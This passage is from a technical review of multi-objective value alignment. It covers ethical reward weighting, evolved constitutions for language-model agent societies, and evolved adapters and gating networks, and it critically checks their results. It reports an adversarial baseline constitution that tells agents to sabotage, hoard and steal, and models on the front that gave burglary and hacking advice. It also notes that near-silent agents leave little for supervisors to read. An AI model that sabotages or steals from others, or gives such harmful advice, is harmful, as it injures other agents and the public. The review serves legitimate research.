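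Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for every finite problem. When the number of policies is finite, any policy that falls short of the best on the top value does so by at least some fixed amount. A large enough weight on that value makes even the smallest shortfall outweigh anything the policy could gain on the other values, and the same reasoning applies to each value further down. Weighted sums can miss trade-offs in the hollows of a front, but a policy chosen by strict priority never lies in a hollow. If policies could vary continuously, the shortfall might be arbitrarily small, and there might be no finite weight large enough.

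In the main experiment, a car must reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps, with safety ranked above comfort and comfort above achievement. The first step found 14 policies. A policy that pursued only achievement would score 10 on achievement, -20 on comfort and -7.5 on safety. The ethical policy scores 6, 0 and 0, and a simple learning algorithm converged on it with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.55. Safety ranks first but has the lowest weight because each weight is only as large as it needs to be on this road, so the weights do not measure how much each value matters.

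The guarantee requires the designer to have a finite model of the environment, a complete ranking of the values, and the agent's own reward function, and to be able to add to the rewards that the agent learns from. The agent must also learn the best policy for the combined reward, because the proof does not cover agents that learn a merely good one. Strict priority lowers the car's achievement by only four points because a completely safe and smooth route happens to exist.

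The car is also the only learner in the experiment, since the pedestrians move at random. When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes related work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that builds ethical rewards for groups of agents. In a variation of the Gathering Game simulation, the agents learned to behave morally while pursuing their own goals.

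### Comparison with evolutionary search

An evolutionary search over tax norms offers no comparable guarantee. It may miss good norm sets, and its scores are valid only if real citizens behave like the simulated ones. But it requires much less information, because it can use any simulation that produces scores, even if the agents' goals and decision rules are unknown.

The methods also differ in computing time. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed their method on an artificial grid world that gains a dimension with each new value. With seven cells per dimension, the calculation took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. Almost all of the time went into the first step. If people reorder the same values, the designer only has to repeat the second and third steps, which took a few thousandths of a second. In the 2026 article,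 the car's behaviour does change with the ranking. An evolutionary search doesn't have to list every state, although more values may require a larger population.

Reinforcement learning can also produce a front. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) describes protocols, such as one for firefighters, that give each action in each state a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (obligatory). If the next state depends only on the current state and action, an exact algorithm is guaranteed to find the scores of all undominated protocols in a finite number of steps. The organisation then chooses among these protocols. But the scores assume that members follow the protocol, so they have the same weakness as scores from a society of fixed evaders.

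### Searching while the agents adapt

A combined method would let the agents respond before scoring a norm set. In an inner loop, the agents live under norm set $N$ and adjust until their behaviour settles into some pattern $\pi^N$. An outer evolutionary search then treats the resulting scores as its objectives:

$$\max_N\ \big(\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v_1}(\pi^N),\ \ldots,\ \mathrm{Algn}_{N,v_m}(\pi^N)\big).$$

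*The AI Economist*, cited in *Social Environment Design* (2024), provides a precedent by using two levels of reinforcement learning to design taxes. For the tax society, the inner loop could use the one-round test, imitation of successful citizens, or reinforcement learning. These methods may predict opposite responses to the same norms, so the designer would need evidence about how the real agents decide, or would have to look for norm sets that do well under all three.

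Adaptation would make the search need much more computation. If citizens needed 54 rounds to settle, like the cars, and each round took as much computation as one evaluation does now, a search of 25 million histories would grow to 1.35 billion. The designer could save time by starting each new norm set with the behaviour agents had learned under its parent, since parent and child are usually similar. However, this could hide other stable outcomes of the same norm set. A society where everyone pays and one where everyone evades might both be stable under the same taxes, and the score would then depend on which behaviour the agents inherited. Running the inner loop from several starting points would reveal this, but would take more computation. The designer would then have to decide whether to judge the norm set by its average outcome or its worst one.

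The outer search would also have to handle abrupt changes in the scores. Near the point where evasion becomes worthwhile, a slightly lower detection chance can change every score sharply, so neighbouring norm sets on the Pareto front may lead to very different societies. A government that cannot set the detection chance precisely would be wise to choose a norm set some distance from that point, even if its scores are a little lower.

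The amount of new work depends on what changes later. If people only reweigh the values, the designer can still use the existing front. If they change what a value means, the designer must rescore the norm sets and probably search again, because the old search may have discarded norm sets that score well under the new formula. If the agents change, all the scores are out of date, but the designer can still use the old norm sets as the starting population for a new search. The government can detect a change in the agents by comparing the evasion it observes with what the simulation predicted.

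If the government updates the norms frequently, agents who expect a revision may act with it in mind, for example by evading taxes now in the hope of lower taxes later. The inner loop would then have to include both the norms and the government's policy for changing them.

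## Evolving written rules for groups of language-model agents

A designer can find out how agents would react to a norm by using language models as the agents and letting them read the norm and decide what to do. The norms can then be sentences instead of numbers, and a list of these sentences is called a constitution. An evolutionary algorithm can evolve constitutions too, but mutation and the effect of a rule on the agents both work differently than they do with numeric norms.

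An algorithm can raise a tax rate from 20% to 22%, but a sentence has no comparable small step, so a language model writes the mutations. It takes a parent constitution and a report on how the society fared, and produces a revised version. Unlike a random change to a tax rate, the revision can be based on an informed guess about why the old rules did badly. The model may therefore need far fewer attempts, though it will probably favour kinds of rule that are familiar from its training data.

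The agents have to interpret the rules. When the tax simulation applies a rate of 20%, every honest agent pays 20%, but an agent with the rule "be helpful" has to work out on each turn what would be helpful, and it may misread or ignore the rule. The score therefore depends on both the constitution and the model. The same constitution could score higher or lower with another model, and the designer would have to rerun the simulation to find out.

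Early work with language models evolved the agents rather than their rules. In the EvolutionaryAgent system, for example, the agents that conform best to social norms reproduce and shape the next norms. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms*, used it to simulate a society from 2000 to 2050, with a new generation every decade. An observer, either a person or a language model, gives each agent a single fitness score based on its behaviour and its answers to a questionnaire. Children inherit their personality, career and worldview from one parent or the other, sometimes with changes made by a language model, and replace the least fit agents. The agents conformed better over the generations, as expected when selection favours conformity, but no score measured whether the norms themselves were good.

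### Constitutional Evolution

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agents fixed and evolves their constitution. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B spend 40 turns on a 6 × 6 grid and see only the tiles around them. Three form the Shelter team, which needs 150 units of wood, and three form the Market team, which needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems. On each turn, an agent can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, attacking or stealing. An attack kills its target a quarter of the time.

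Every ten turns, a part of the simulation called the Overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two of the six survive. Because elimination depends only on rank, an agent can protect itself by harming a rival as well as by working harder.

The search keeps three separate populations, called islands, of ten constitutions each. In each of 30 iterations, it picks a parent constitution from every island, has GPT-OSS-120B rewrite it, and scores the result with two simulations. Every five iterations, the best fifth of each island's constitutions moves to the next island. Isolation lets the islands develop different solutions, and migration spreads the successful ones.

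The search also uses MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into a grid by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. Researchers usually use it to preserve good solutions of different kinds. Kumar and colleagues' grid has eight bands for the number of rules and eight for the score. It therefore separates long constitutions from short ones and preserves weaker ones as possible parents, but it does not separate constitutions that lead to peaceful societies from those that lead to productive ones.

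The whole search tests about 90 new constitutions in 180 simulations and costs $50 to $100. It uses a tiny fraction of the evaluations in Riad and colleagues' five-value tax search, so it depends on the language model generating good candidates.

Kumar and colleagues compared the evolved constitution with three others, running each ten times. The first tells agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, based on principles Anthropic has used for its models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the second in a single attempt. The third tells agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and look after themselves, and was also the starting point of the search.

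| Constitution | Stability score | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Model-written | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial | 0 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in strict order of priority:

1. Deposit any resource the team needs immediately.
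2. Keep your total deposits above the lowest teammate's.
3. Gather a needed resource when carrying none.
4. Move towards the resource your team is shortest of.
5. Give surplus resources to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast a location only if it holds at least two needed units.
7. Do not attack or steal unless attacked in the same turn.

The first rule appeared at iteration 23, along with the highest score of the search, 0.577. That score was an average of only two runs, and the average over ten was 0.556.

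### Less talk, more work

Messages and gifts, the "social actions" in the table, made up 62.2% of actions under the helpful, harmless and honest rules but only 0.9% under the evolved ones. In one complete run with the evolved constitution, the agents sent three broadcasts. Kumar and colleagues argue that agents that follow the same specific rules can predict one another and have less need to talk.

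A simpler explanation is that each agent could do only one thing per turn, so an agent that announced it was carrying wood had to wait another turn to deposit it. The result shows that talking is wasteful when it takes as long as working, which is often not the case for real software agents. Communication may also have benefits that this score doesn't measure. For example, people who supervise agents by reading their messages would learn little from a group that sends only three messages.

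The comparison with the model-written constitution is not entirely fair, because Claude had one attempt and no feedback. Kumar and colleagues state that Claude had full knowledge of the objective, but the prompt they print omits the scoring formula and says the game has no explicit winner. The gap between 0.332 and 0.556 is good evidence that trial and feedback help, but it does not show that a language model needs evolution to write rules this good.

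The productivity figures don't fit the published rules of the game either. The two projects need 300 units in total. Eliminations leave the agents at most 180 turns between them. They gather one unit per turn and need more turns to deposit it, so they could not have reached 91% under these rules. The simulation may have used smaller targets or let agents gather more at a time. The ranking of the constitutions could still be right, since they were presumably all tested in the same simulation.

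### One score or three objectives

Kumar and colleagues' search maximises a single number:

$$S=\max(0,\ 0.5P+0.3V-0.2C).$$

Productivity $P$ is the average completion of the two projects, survival $V$ is the fraction of agents alive at the end, and conflict $C$ is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. This is scalarisation by a weighted sum, and the weights imply trade-offs that a committee might well object to if it saw them written out. One attack lowers the score by 0.02, the same as a loss of 12 units of wood. A death beyond those the Overseer causes lowers it by another 0.05, the same as a loss of 30 units of wood.

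Kumar and colleagues include survival to protect the worst-off agents. But the Overseer eliminates four agents whatever the constitution, so rules can lower survival by encouraging killing and can never raise it above 33%. In the three non-adversarial conditions, survival simply adds 0.1 to the score. Conflict is zero under both the evolved rules and the helpful, harmless and honest ones. The entire difference between those two therefore comes from productivity:

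$$0.5\times(0.912-0.298)=0.307=0.556-0.249.$$

With productivity, survival and peacefulness as separate objectives, the evolved constitution dominates the other three. The helpful, harmless and honest constitution dominates the adversarial one. The only trade-off is between the helpful, harmless and honest constitution and the model-written one. The model-written constitution is 21 points more productive but leads to about one attack or theft per run. The weighted sum favours the helpful, harmless and honest constitution over it only if conflict has more than about 2.3 times the weight of productivity.

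As a robustness check, Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights. The evolved constitution always beat the helpful, harmless and honest one, which always beat the adversarial one. This result was almost guaranteed, because a candidate that dominates another has the higher weighted sum for every set of positive weights. The check left out the model-written constitution, the only one whose rank could have changed.

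A Pareto search over the same three objectives would probably find little. The evolved constitution already has the highest possible survival and the lowest possible conflict, so it dominates every constitution with lower productivity. Any rival on the front would have to be more productive, and only nine points of improvement remain. If the rival was also peaceful and lost no more agents, it would dominate the evolved constitution, leaving no trade-off between them. The only open question is whether some violence could raise productivity further.

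Treating the two teams' projects as separate objectives would show whether some rules help one team at the other's expense. Average productivity cannot show this, because an average of 91% could mean that both projects are 91% complete, or that one is finished and the other is at 82%. Kumar and colleagues also say that a society fails if all its survivors belong to one team, but the score does not include this condition.

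Honesty is another candidate objective. It is one of the three principles in the baseline, but no part of the score measures it, so the search did not directly reward agents for sharing information. A Pareto front with productivity on one axis and useful, truthful communication on the other would show how much productivity agents lose by communicating. MAP-Elites could approximate this front if the designer replaced the score bands with bands for the amount of communication and kept the most productive constitution in each cell.

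Two simulations per constitution are too few for such a search. Under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, the score had a standard deviation of 0.05. Since survival and conflict were constant, this corresponds to a standard deviation in productivity of about 10 points for one run and 7 points for the average of two. Constitutions whose productivity was high by chance could easily fill the Pareto front, so the designer would need to retest those with similar scores.

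### Evolved rules against rules made by vote

The constitutions discussed so far come from outside the group. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares this approach with letting agents write their own. In the deliberation condition, agents start with a blank constitution. Every ten turns, each agent may propose up to two amendments, which the agents then vote on without debate, with a majority needed to pass. In the evolution condition, agents follow a finished constitution from the first turn. A control group has no constitution.

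The experiment used six agents and the same model as before, in three settings. The first was a longer version of the gridworld. The second was a trading game in which agents exchanged resources without knowing what the others needed. The third was a public goods game in which each agent received ten tokens per round and decided how many to put into a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each agent earns more by contributing nothing. The researchers also ran the public goods game with lower multipliers, using the constitution evolved for the 1.5 multiplier. The table gives average stability scores over ten runs.

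| Setting | No constitution | Deliberation | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

In the gridworld, the evolved constitution had the same seven rules as Kumar and colleagues'. Agents could now send a message and act in the same turn, and the evolved rules still did best, with a productivity of 92% compared with 62% without a constitution. So the advantage does not depend entirely on messages using up turns. But over 80 turns the Overseer had time to eliminate everyone, and no agent survived in any of the 30 gridworld runs. A "stability" of 0.458 therefore describes a society with no members left. Making survival a separate objective would make this easy to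 see.

In trading, no method made a significant difference. Niranjani and colleagues argue that a good trade depends on what the other party privately needs, so a general rule adds little to the model's own judgement of each case.

### Did punishment make the difference?

In the public goods game, an agent can spend a token to reduce another agent's wealth by 3. Under the evolved constitution, agents must contribute all ten tokens, punish anyone who contributed less, and announce each round that they will contribute. None of the 30 deliberating groups across the three settings adopted a rule under which agents pay to punish one another. They wrote rules for minimum contributions, redistribution and "automatic" penalties, although nothing in the simulation enforced these. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of evolution's advantage to punishment and suggest that self-governing groups are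 reluctant to punish their own members.

However, the researchers gave the two methods different information. The prompt for evolving constitutions included the scoring formula and explained that full contribution was best for the group, and a prompt for judging the constitutions mentioned free-riding and the strategic use of punishment. The deliberating agents knew that they could punish, but their prompts did not include the formula. It is therefore hard to tell how much of what the evolved constitutions contained came from the researchers' prompts rather than from evolution.

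Punishment may also have mattered less than the instruction to contribute. Productivity in this game is average wealth divided by what an agent would earn from full contribution over all 40 rounds. Since eliminated agents stop earning, a group that always contributes in full scores exactly 0.75. Agents under the evolved rules averaged 0.744, so they had almost nobody to punish. The threat of punishment might have kept them contributing, but the researchers did not test the constitution without it.

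The published figures suggest that agents punished one another more when they had no constitution. At a multiplier of 1, the pool neither creates nor destroys wealth, so productivity should be 0.75 regardless of how much the agents contribute. Without a constitution, it was about 0.65. Roughly 58 punishment tokens per run would explain both the missing wealth and stability scores slightly lower than expected from productivity and survival. But the appendix defines conflict as punishment spending and lists it as zero in every run of this game.

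### Rules that outlive their circumstances

At a multiplier of 0.75, ten tokens in the pool return only 7.5 to the group, but the evolved constitution still requires everyone to contribute. This condition went from the best of the three to the worst. Deliberating agents could see the multiplier and did better than the control group at every multiplier.

The evolved constitution's score hardly changed between multipliers of 1.5 and 0.75, but its agents' earnings fell by half, from about 15 tokens a round to about 7.5. The score did not reflect this loss because the benchmark for productivity, earnings under full contribution, also fell by half. Agents who kept all their tokens would have earned 10 a round and had the maximum productivity score.

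Unlike a fixed tax rate, a written rule can contain a condition, such as "contribute everything if the multiplier is above 1, and otherwise nothing". The search gave that rule no advantage over one that always requires full contribution, because it tested every candidate at a multiplier of 1.5. A designer could treat the agents' wealth at each multiplier as a separate objective, and the conditional rule would then dominate the unconditional one. Niranjani and colleagues instead propose evolving a constitution first and then letting the agents amend it as conditions change. Their results come from one model and groups of six, and they make no claims about real-world use.

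### No Pareto search over constitutions yet

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to run a true multi-objective search over written rules for a group of interacting language-model agents. The searches by Kumar and colleagues and by Niranjani and colleagues both maximise a single stability score. Several other projects come close in different ways.

*LLM Economist* (2025) designs taxes for a simulated population of language-model workers, who each have a biography and adjust how much they work. This is close to the tax society with reacting agents, but it does not evolve a Pareto front of tax codes. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) improves the prompts and chooses the models for a team of agents, using a single weight to balance quality against cost.

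The nearest method is probably the one in *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which evolves short written policies for a single agent. The policies cover how to plan, use tools, check results and decide when to stop, and the objectives are task performance, the quality of the steps taken, and safety. In each generation, the method picks the best available parent for each objective and gives a language model a description of what went wrong on that objective. The language model then writes a new policy, and an archive keeps every undominated candidate. Jiang and colleagues report better task performance and better steps than a weighted-sum search achieved with the same number of trials. They also mention AgentBreeder, which considers capability and safety when it searches for ways to organise several agents, but does not change the rules of a society.

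Applying the single-agent method to Kumar and colleagues' gridworld would not require evaluating many more candidates than they already did. The method evaluates $1+mG$ candidates for $m$ objectives and $G$ generations, or 91 for three objectives and 30 generations. Kumar and colleagues tested about that many when searching for a single best score.

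## Evolving model weights for several values

The candidates in an evolutionary search can also be versions of one language model. Each version has a small adjustment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the objectives are scores for its answers. The algorithm tests each version separately and the versions never interact, so a population with a wide range of trade-offs is not the same as a group of agents that behaves well together.

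### How EvoPref breeds adapters

EvoPref (Guo and colleagues, May 2026) evolves 32 adjustments to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model with about seven billion weights. It is meant to prevent preference collapse, in which training on people's preferences leaves a model with a narrow range of answers that neglects minority preferences.

Each candidate is a low-rank adapter, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

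$$W'=W+BA.$$

A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, as in EvoPref, the two together have only about 131,000. Mutation adds random noise to these entries. Crossover blends the factors of two parents separately:

$$A'=\gamma A_1+(1-\gamma)A_2,\qquad B'=\gamma B_1+(1-\gamma)B_2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. This keeps the child as small as its parents, whereas averaging the two products could double the rank. But the child's adjustment is not an average of its parents' adjustments:

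$$B'A'=\gamma^2B_1A_1+(1-\gamma)^2B_2A_2+\gamma(1-\gamma)(B_1A_2+B_2A_1).$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.5, the child gets a quarter of each parent's adjustment, plus cross terms that neither parent had. Each adjustment is the product of two factors, so it stays the same if both factors change sign. Two parents that behave identically can therefore have opposite factors, in which case their child would have no adjustment. This makes crossover safest between closely related parents.

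The search has three objectives. A reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, scores helpfulness. The safety classifier Llama Guard scores harmlessness, and accuracy on 100 questions from the TruthfulQA test measures honesty.

NSGA-II selects the parents, and a separate archive preserves variety. The archive is a grid like the one in MAP-Elites, with ten bands for each score and 1,000 cells in total. A new adapter enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it dominates the adapter already there. For crossover, one parent comes from the archive, so an adapter dropped from the population can still be a parent. The archive is broader than a Pareto front because it can keep an adapter that is dominated by one in another cell.

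The final archives held 187 adapters on average. Some scored above 0.85 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness, while others scored above 0.95 on harmlessness and 0.72 on helpfulness. The correlation between the two scores was -0.67. Honesty conflicted weakly with helpfulness and hardly at all with harmlessness.

### What the EvoPref results support

Guo and colleagues gave every method 48 GPU-hours and ran each 30 times, and the table gives medians. DPO and ORPO are gradient methods that train one model on pairs of better and worse answers. CMA-ES evolves adapters for a weighted sum of the three scores, and MOEA/D uses 32 fixed weightings of those scores.

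| Method | Coverage | Collapse rate | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% | 23.3% | 74.9% |
| ORPO | 70.0% | 20.6% | 75.0% |
| CMA-ES | 72.5% | 18.1% | 74.0% |
| MOEA/D | 76.9% | 15.5% | 74.5% |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2% | 14.1% | 74.8% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 11.0% | 75.5% |

Coverage is the share of 50 prompt groups on which accuracy exceeds 60%. The collapse rate is the share of prompts that get answers built almost entirely on one template. RewardBench measures agreement with preference judgements.

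EvoPref is only slightly better than ORPO in quality. It scores half a point higher on RewardBench, and the middle half of its runs (74.6% to 76.3%) nearly matches ORPO's (74.1% to 76.0%). Its main advantage is variety, where it leads by much more. That lead persisted on 500 real user queries from outside the training data, where coverage was 79.8% for EvoPref and 67.1% for ORPO.

The comparison of coverage may not be fair, because ORPO returns one model and EvoPref returns more than a hundred. EvoPref has a built-in advantage if a prompt group counts as covered when any adapter in the archive handles it. Guo and colleagues do not explain how they apply the measure to an archive. Their definition also cannot produce the published figures without further averaging, because a share of 50 groups is a multiple of 2%, so the median of 30 such shares is a whole number.

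The variety seems to come more from the archive and crowding distance than from treating the values as separate objectives. Without either one, EvoPref covers less than CMA-ES, which merges the values into one score. Removing crossover lowers coverage less, to 79.0%. Coverage is 75.1% with a population of eight and 84.2% with a population of 64.

Random search covers 68.8%, more than DPO, although its RewardBench score is only 71.3%. It is therefore unclear how much EvoPref's search adds to Mistral's own abilities. EvoPref starts from small random adapters and tests about 1,600 in total, very few for a search over millions of weights. The results do not include Mistral without an adapter, a comparison that would have helped to show what the search adds.

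The scorers are another weakness. Llama Guard guides the search and also scores the safety test of 500 adversarial prompts, on which EvoPref gets 91.2% and ORPO 89.7%. The full TruthfulQA test has 817 questions, including the 100 used in the search. EvoPref's 1.8-point lead over ORPO is about 15 questions, so it could come entirely from those 100. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their scorers measure alignment imperfectly and that they had no human evaluation.

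Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. A stronger model might collapse less to begin with or respond differently to random weight changes. Preliminary experiments at 13 billion parameters showed similar trends, but Guo and colleagues expect that models with 70 billion or more would need surrogates or other shortcuts. The evidence supports only the claim that, on one older model with automated scorers, a search that preserves variety found a more varied set of adapters than a single gradient run did.

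Their mathematical argument adds little to this. It predicts that the search will cover at least a share

$$1-e^{-\mu T/(g^m c)}$$

of the possible kinds of behaviour, where $\mu$ is the population size, $T$ the number of generations, $g^m$ the number of cells and $c$ the number of cells per kind. Guo and colleagues say that this gives about 80% for their settings, close to the observed coverage. With their values of 32, 50, 1,000 and 4, it gives 33%.

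*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a different EvoPref, which uses Llama-3-8B, two objectives and 200 generations. It reports 28 undominated adapters that cover 81.7% of a 75-cell grid, which is impossible if each adapter occupies one cell. Its figures should not be combined with those above.

### Evolving the mixture instead of the model

Evolutionary Soups (August 2026), by Kong and colleagues, leaves the difficult training to gradient methods. For each objective, they first train an expert, a low-rank adapter on Llama-2-7B, and then freeze it. Evolution works only on a small gating network that decides how much of each expert to use. At every layer of the model, the gating network reads the internal state $h$ and produces weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. The layer's output is

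$$o=F(h)+\sum_i\lambda_i(h)\,\Delta_i(h),$$

where $F$ is the layer's ordinary calculation and $\Delta_i$ is the adjustment from expert $i$. The mixture can therefore change with the prompt and from layer to layer. A question about burglary can get more of the safety expert than a question about holidays. Kong and colleagues estimated the benefit by searching for the best mixture for each prompt. Compared with using the user's own weights as the mixture, this raised the weighted total by up to 13.1% on one task and 24.7% on another.

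The three tasks were Beaver, which balances helpfulness against safety; Assistant, which balances harmlessness, helpfulness and humour; and Summary, which balances a summary's quality, its faithfulness and its similarity in meaning to the source. In each generation, the algorithm discards dominated gating networks, then fills the new population by repeatedly adding the network that increases the hypervolume most. Users state their weights only after the search, and a lookup finds the evolved network that suits them best.

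The main baselines also combine trained experts. Rewarded Soups averages their weights, MOD combines their predictions for each next word, and HoE trains a gating system by gradient descent. A fourth, RiC, puts the desired trade-off in the prompt. The hypervolumes for Beaver, measured from -0.1 on both scores with a maximum of 1.21, were:

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.807 | 0.888 |
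| With crowding distance instead of hypervolume | 0.786 | 0.879 |
| With one mixture for all layers | 0.654 | 0.871 |
| Gradient-trained gating (HoE) | 0.603 | 0.846 |

The evolved gating network beats HoE by 34% on Llama but by only 5% on Qwen. HoE also differs in design, with separate parts that process the prompt and the user's preference, so the gap can't be attributed to evolution alone. For the other two tasks, Kong and colleagues give the hypervolumes only in a chart, and in the text they rank Evolutionary Soups first or second.

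Another measure was the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible scores, averaged over many sets of user weights. Evolutionary Soups reduced it by 28% on Beaver, 20% on Summary and 12% on Assistant, compared with the best baseline that users can adjust without retraining. Part of this reduction comes from the lookup, because Evolutionary Soups may use any network on its front for a given user, while each baseline must use the mixture that the user's weights prescribe. With equal weights on Beaver, MOD's prescribed mixture scored 0.463, although its helpfulness expert alone would have scored at least 0.49. Giving every method the same lookup would be a fairer test.

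A sixth method, MORLHF, trains a separate model for each set of weights, and Kong and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. But it had a lower average weighted score than Evolutionary Soups on two of the three tasks. Even with all the weight on safety in Beaver, it scored 0.65, while Rewarded Soups scored 0.96. MORLHF probably needed better training, so its results do not show how much a system loses by combining frozen experts.

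### What the theorems assume

The first of Kong and colleagues' three theorems is that, for any user, the lookup returns the best network on the evolved front. This follows from the definition of the lookup. That network is the best possible one only if the search has found the true front.

The second theorem is that gating by prompt and layer can reach outcomes that no fixed mixture can match. It assumes that the best mixture can be determined from the internal state and varies smoothly with it, and that the gating network can be as wide as necessary. The network in the experiments has 256 hidden units, and the theorem does not show that evolution will find good settings for it.

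The third theorem covers both luck and progress. Its bound on the chance that an inferior network survives one round is

$$\rho=2\exp\left(-\frac{2D\delta^2}{(b-a)^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of prompts, $\delta$ is how far the network falls short, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible scores. With 1,024 prompts and scores from 0 to 1, a shortfall of 0.05 gives a bound of about 1%. For a shortfall below about 0.018, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

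The hypervolume can fall within a generation under the algorithm's selection rule, even when both populations are scored on the same prompts. This contradicts the paper's claim that it never does. Suppose the population is limited to two networks, which score (1, 0.35) and (0.35, 1). Measured from zero, they dominate an area of 0.5775. If a new network scores (0.6, 0.6), the rule picks it first because it dominates the largest area on its own, 0.36, and then adds one of the others. The new pair dominates an area of only 0.50. The proof assumes that picking the best network at each step gives the best set, which need not be true even with two objectives. In practice the losses may be small and rare, and comparing the new set with the old one before replacing it would prevent them.

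### Adding up weight changes without evolution

A designer can also build a front without evolving anything. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, train one weight change $\theta_i$ for each value and add them up:

$$\pi(\omega)=\pi_{\text{base}}+\sum_i\omega_i\theta_i.$$

Earlier methods of this kind make the weights $\omega_i$ add up to 1, so raising one weight means lowering another. Xu and colleagues let each weight vary independently from 0 to 1, so two values can both have full weight. They test many combinations and keep the undominated ones.

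Adding up the changes works badly if they interfere with one another. The training therefore penalises statistical dependence between each new change and the earlier ones. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with Llama-2-7B, the reward-model scores were:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | -0.43 | -0.33 |
| Neither improvement | -0.14 | 0.10 |
| Independent weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
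| Reduced dependence only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Reducing the dependence between the changes accounts for most of the gain. Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that more independent changes align a model better, but they assume that dependence is harmful. Two values might benefit from the same change, and removing the overlap would then discard something useful.

The amount of training grows in proportion to the number of values, but the number of weight combinations grows much faster. With eleven settings per weight, there are 121 combinations for two values and 161,051 for five. An evolutionary algorithm could search these combinations when there are too many to test them all, so the two approaches can be used together.

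| | EvoPref | Evolutionary Soups | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable part | A whole adapter | The mixture, by prompt and layer | One weight per value |
| Main cost | 48 GPU-hours | 502 GPU-hours over three tasks | One training run per value, plus testing |
| Reach | Any adapter the search can find | Mixtures of the frozen experts | Fixed sums of the trained changes |
| Automated scorers | Guide the whole search | Train the experts and guide the search | Sort and evaluate the results |

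The GPU-hours were measured on different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. Of the 502 hours for Evolutionary Soups, 152 went into training the experts. MORLHF needed about 10 hours for each set of weights on Beaver, so the evolved front, at 55 hours, uses less compute only if someone wants more than five trade-offs. On the other two tasks, the threshold is about eleven.

A mixture of models can land in a non-convex region of the Pareto front. MOD's equal mixture on Beaver did, since its equally weighted score was lower than either expert's. Guo and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both argue that evolution can reach such regions and simpler mixing cannot, but this limit applies to training on a weighted sum of scores, which is different from mixing models. The stronger argument for evolved gating is that the best mixture depends on the prompt, which a fixed sum cannot reflect.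 Kong and colleagues did not include Xu and colleagues' method among their baselines, so it is unclear whether evolved gating is worth the extra computation.

Xu and colleagues depend least on reward models, because they train directly on preference pairs. They still need scores to sort the combinations, and they had to train their own reward model for honesty. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, estimate how many noisy human comparisons are needed to infer how people trade off values. The number is proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$ for $d$ values and an error of $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Their result assumes that people judge by a weighted sum, so it doesn't cover people who refuse to trade one value for another.

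### Deploying several versions together

An operator might want to give each agent in a team a different model from the front, with cautious models for sensitive jobs and more helpful ones for routine work. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing adapters by context, but neither they nor Kong and colleagues had their models work together.

The versions' separate safety scores don't determine the team's score. Suppose one version handles 95% of risky requests safely and another handles 76%. If users refused by one version can ask the other, the team is safe only when both versions are, which is between 71% and 76% of the time. If both must approve every answer, the team is safe between 95% and 100% of the time. The operator would therefore have to test the versions under the actual rules for passing on and approving work, and measure how often they fail on the same requests, since versions of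 one base model may well share its weaknesses.

A test also needs uniform teams for comparison. Shen and colleagues found that a team could be less ethical than a single agent even when every member ran on the same model, so a bad result from a mixed team would not prove that mixing caused it. The operator could run the same jobs with all-cautious teams, all-helpful teams, and mixed teams. In the mixed teams, the operator could also swap which version acts as manager.

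The differences between versions might also disappear once the agents talk to each other. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, the majority could hold a group to an opinion its members would not otherwise have reached. To test whether the cautious members stay cautious, researchers could start a mixed team from different majorities and compare each agent's answers before and after discussion.

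The most helpful models on the front can also be unsafe. In Evolutionary Soups, they gave advice on breaking into a house and hacking a network, and they stay on the front because no other model is more helpful. Before forming any team, the operator should exclude such models with a minimum safety score and check that the remaining ones meet it on new prompts.

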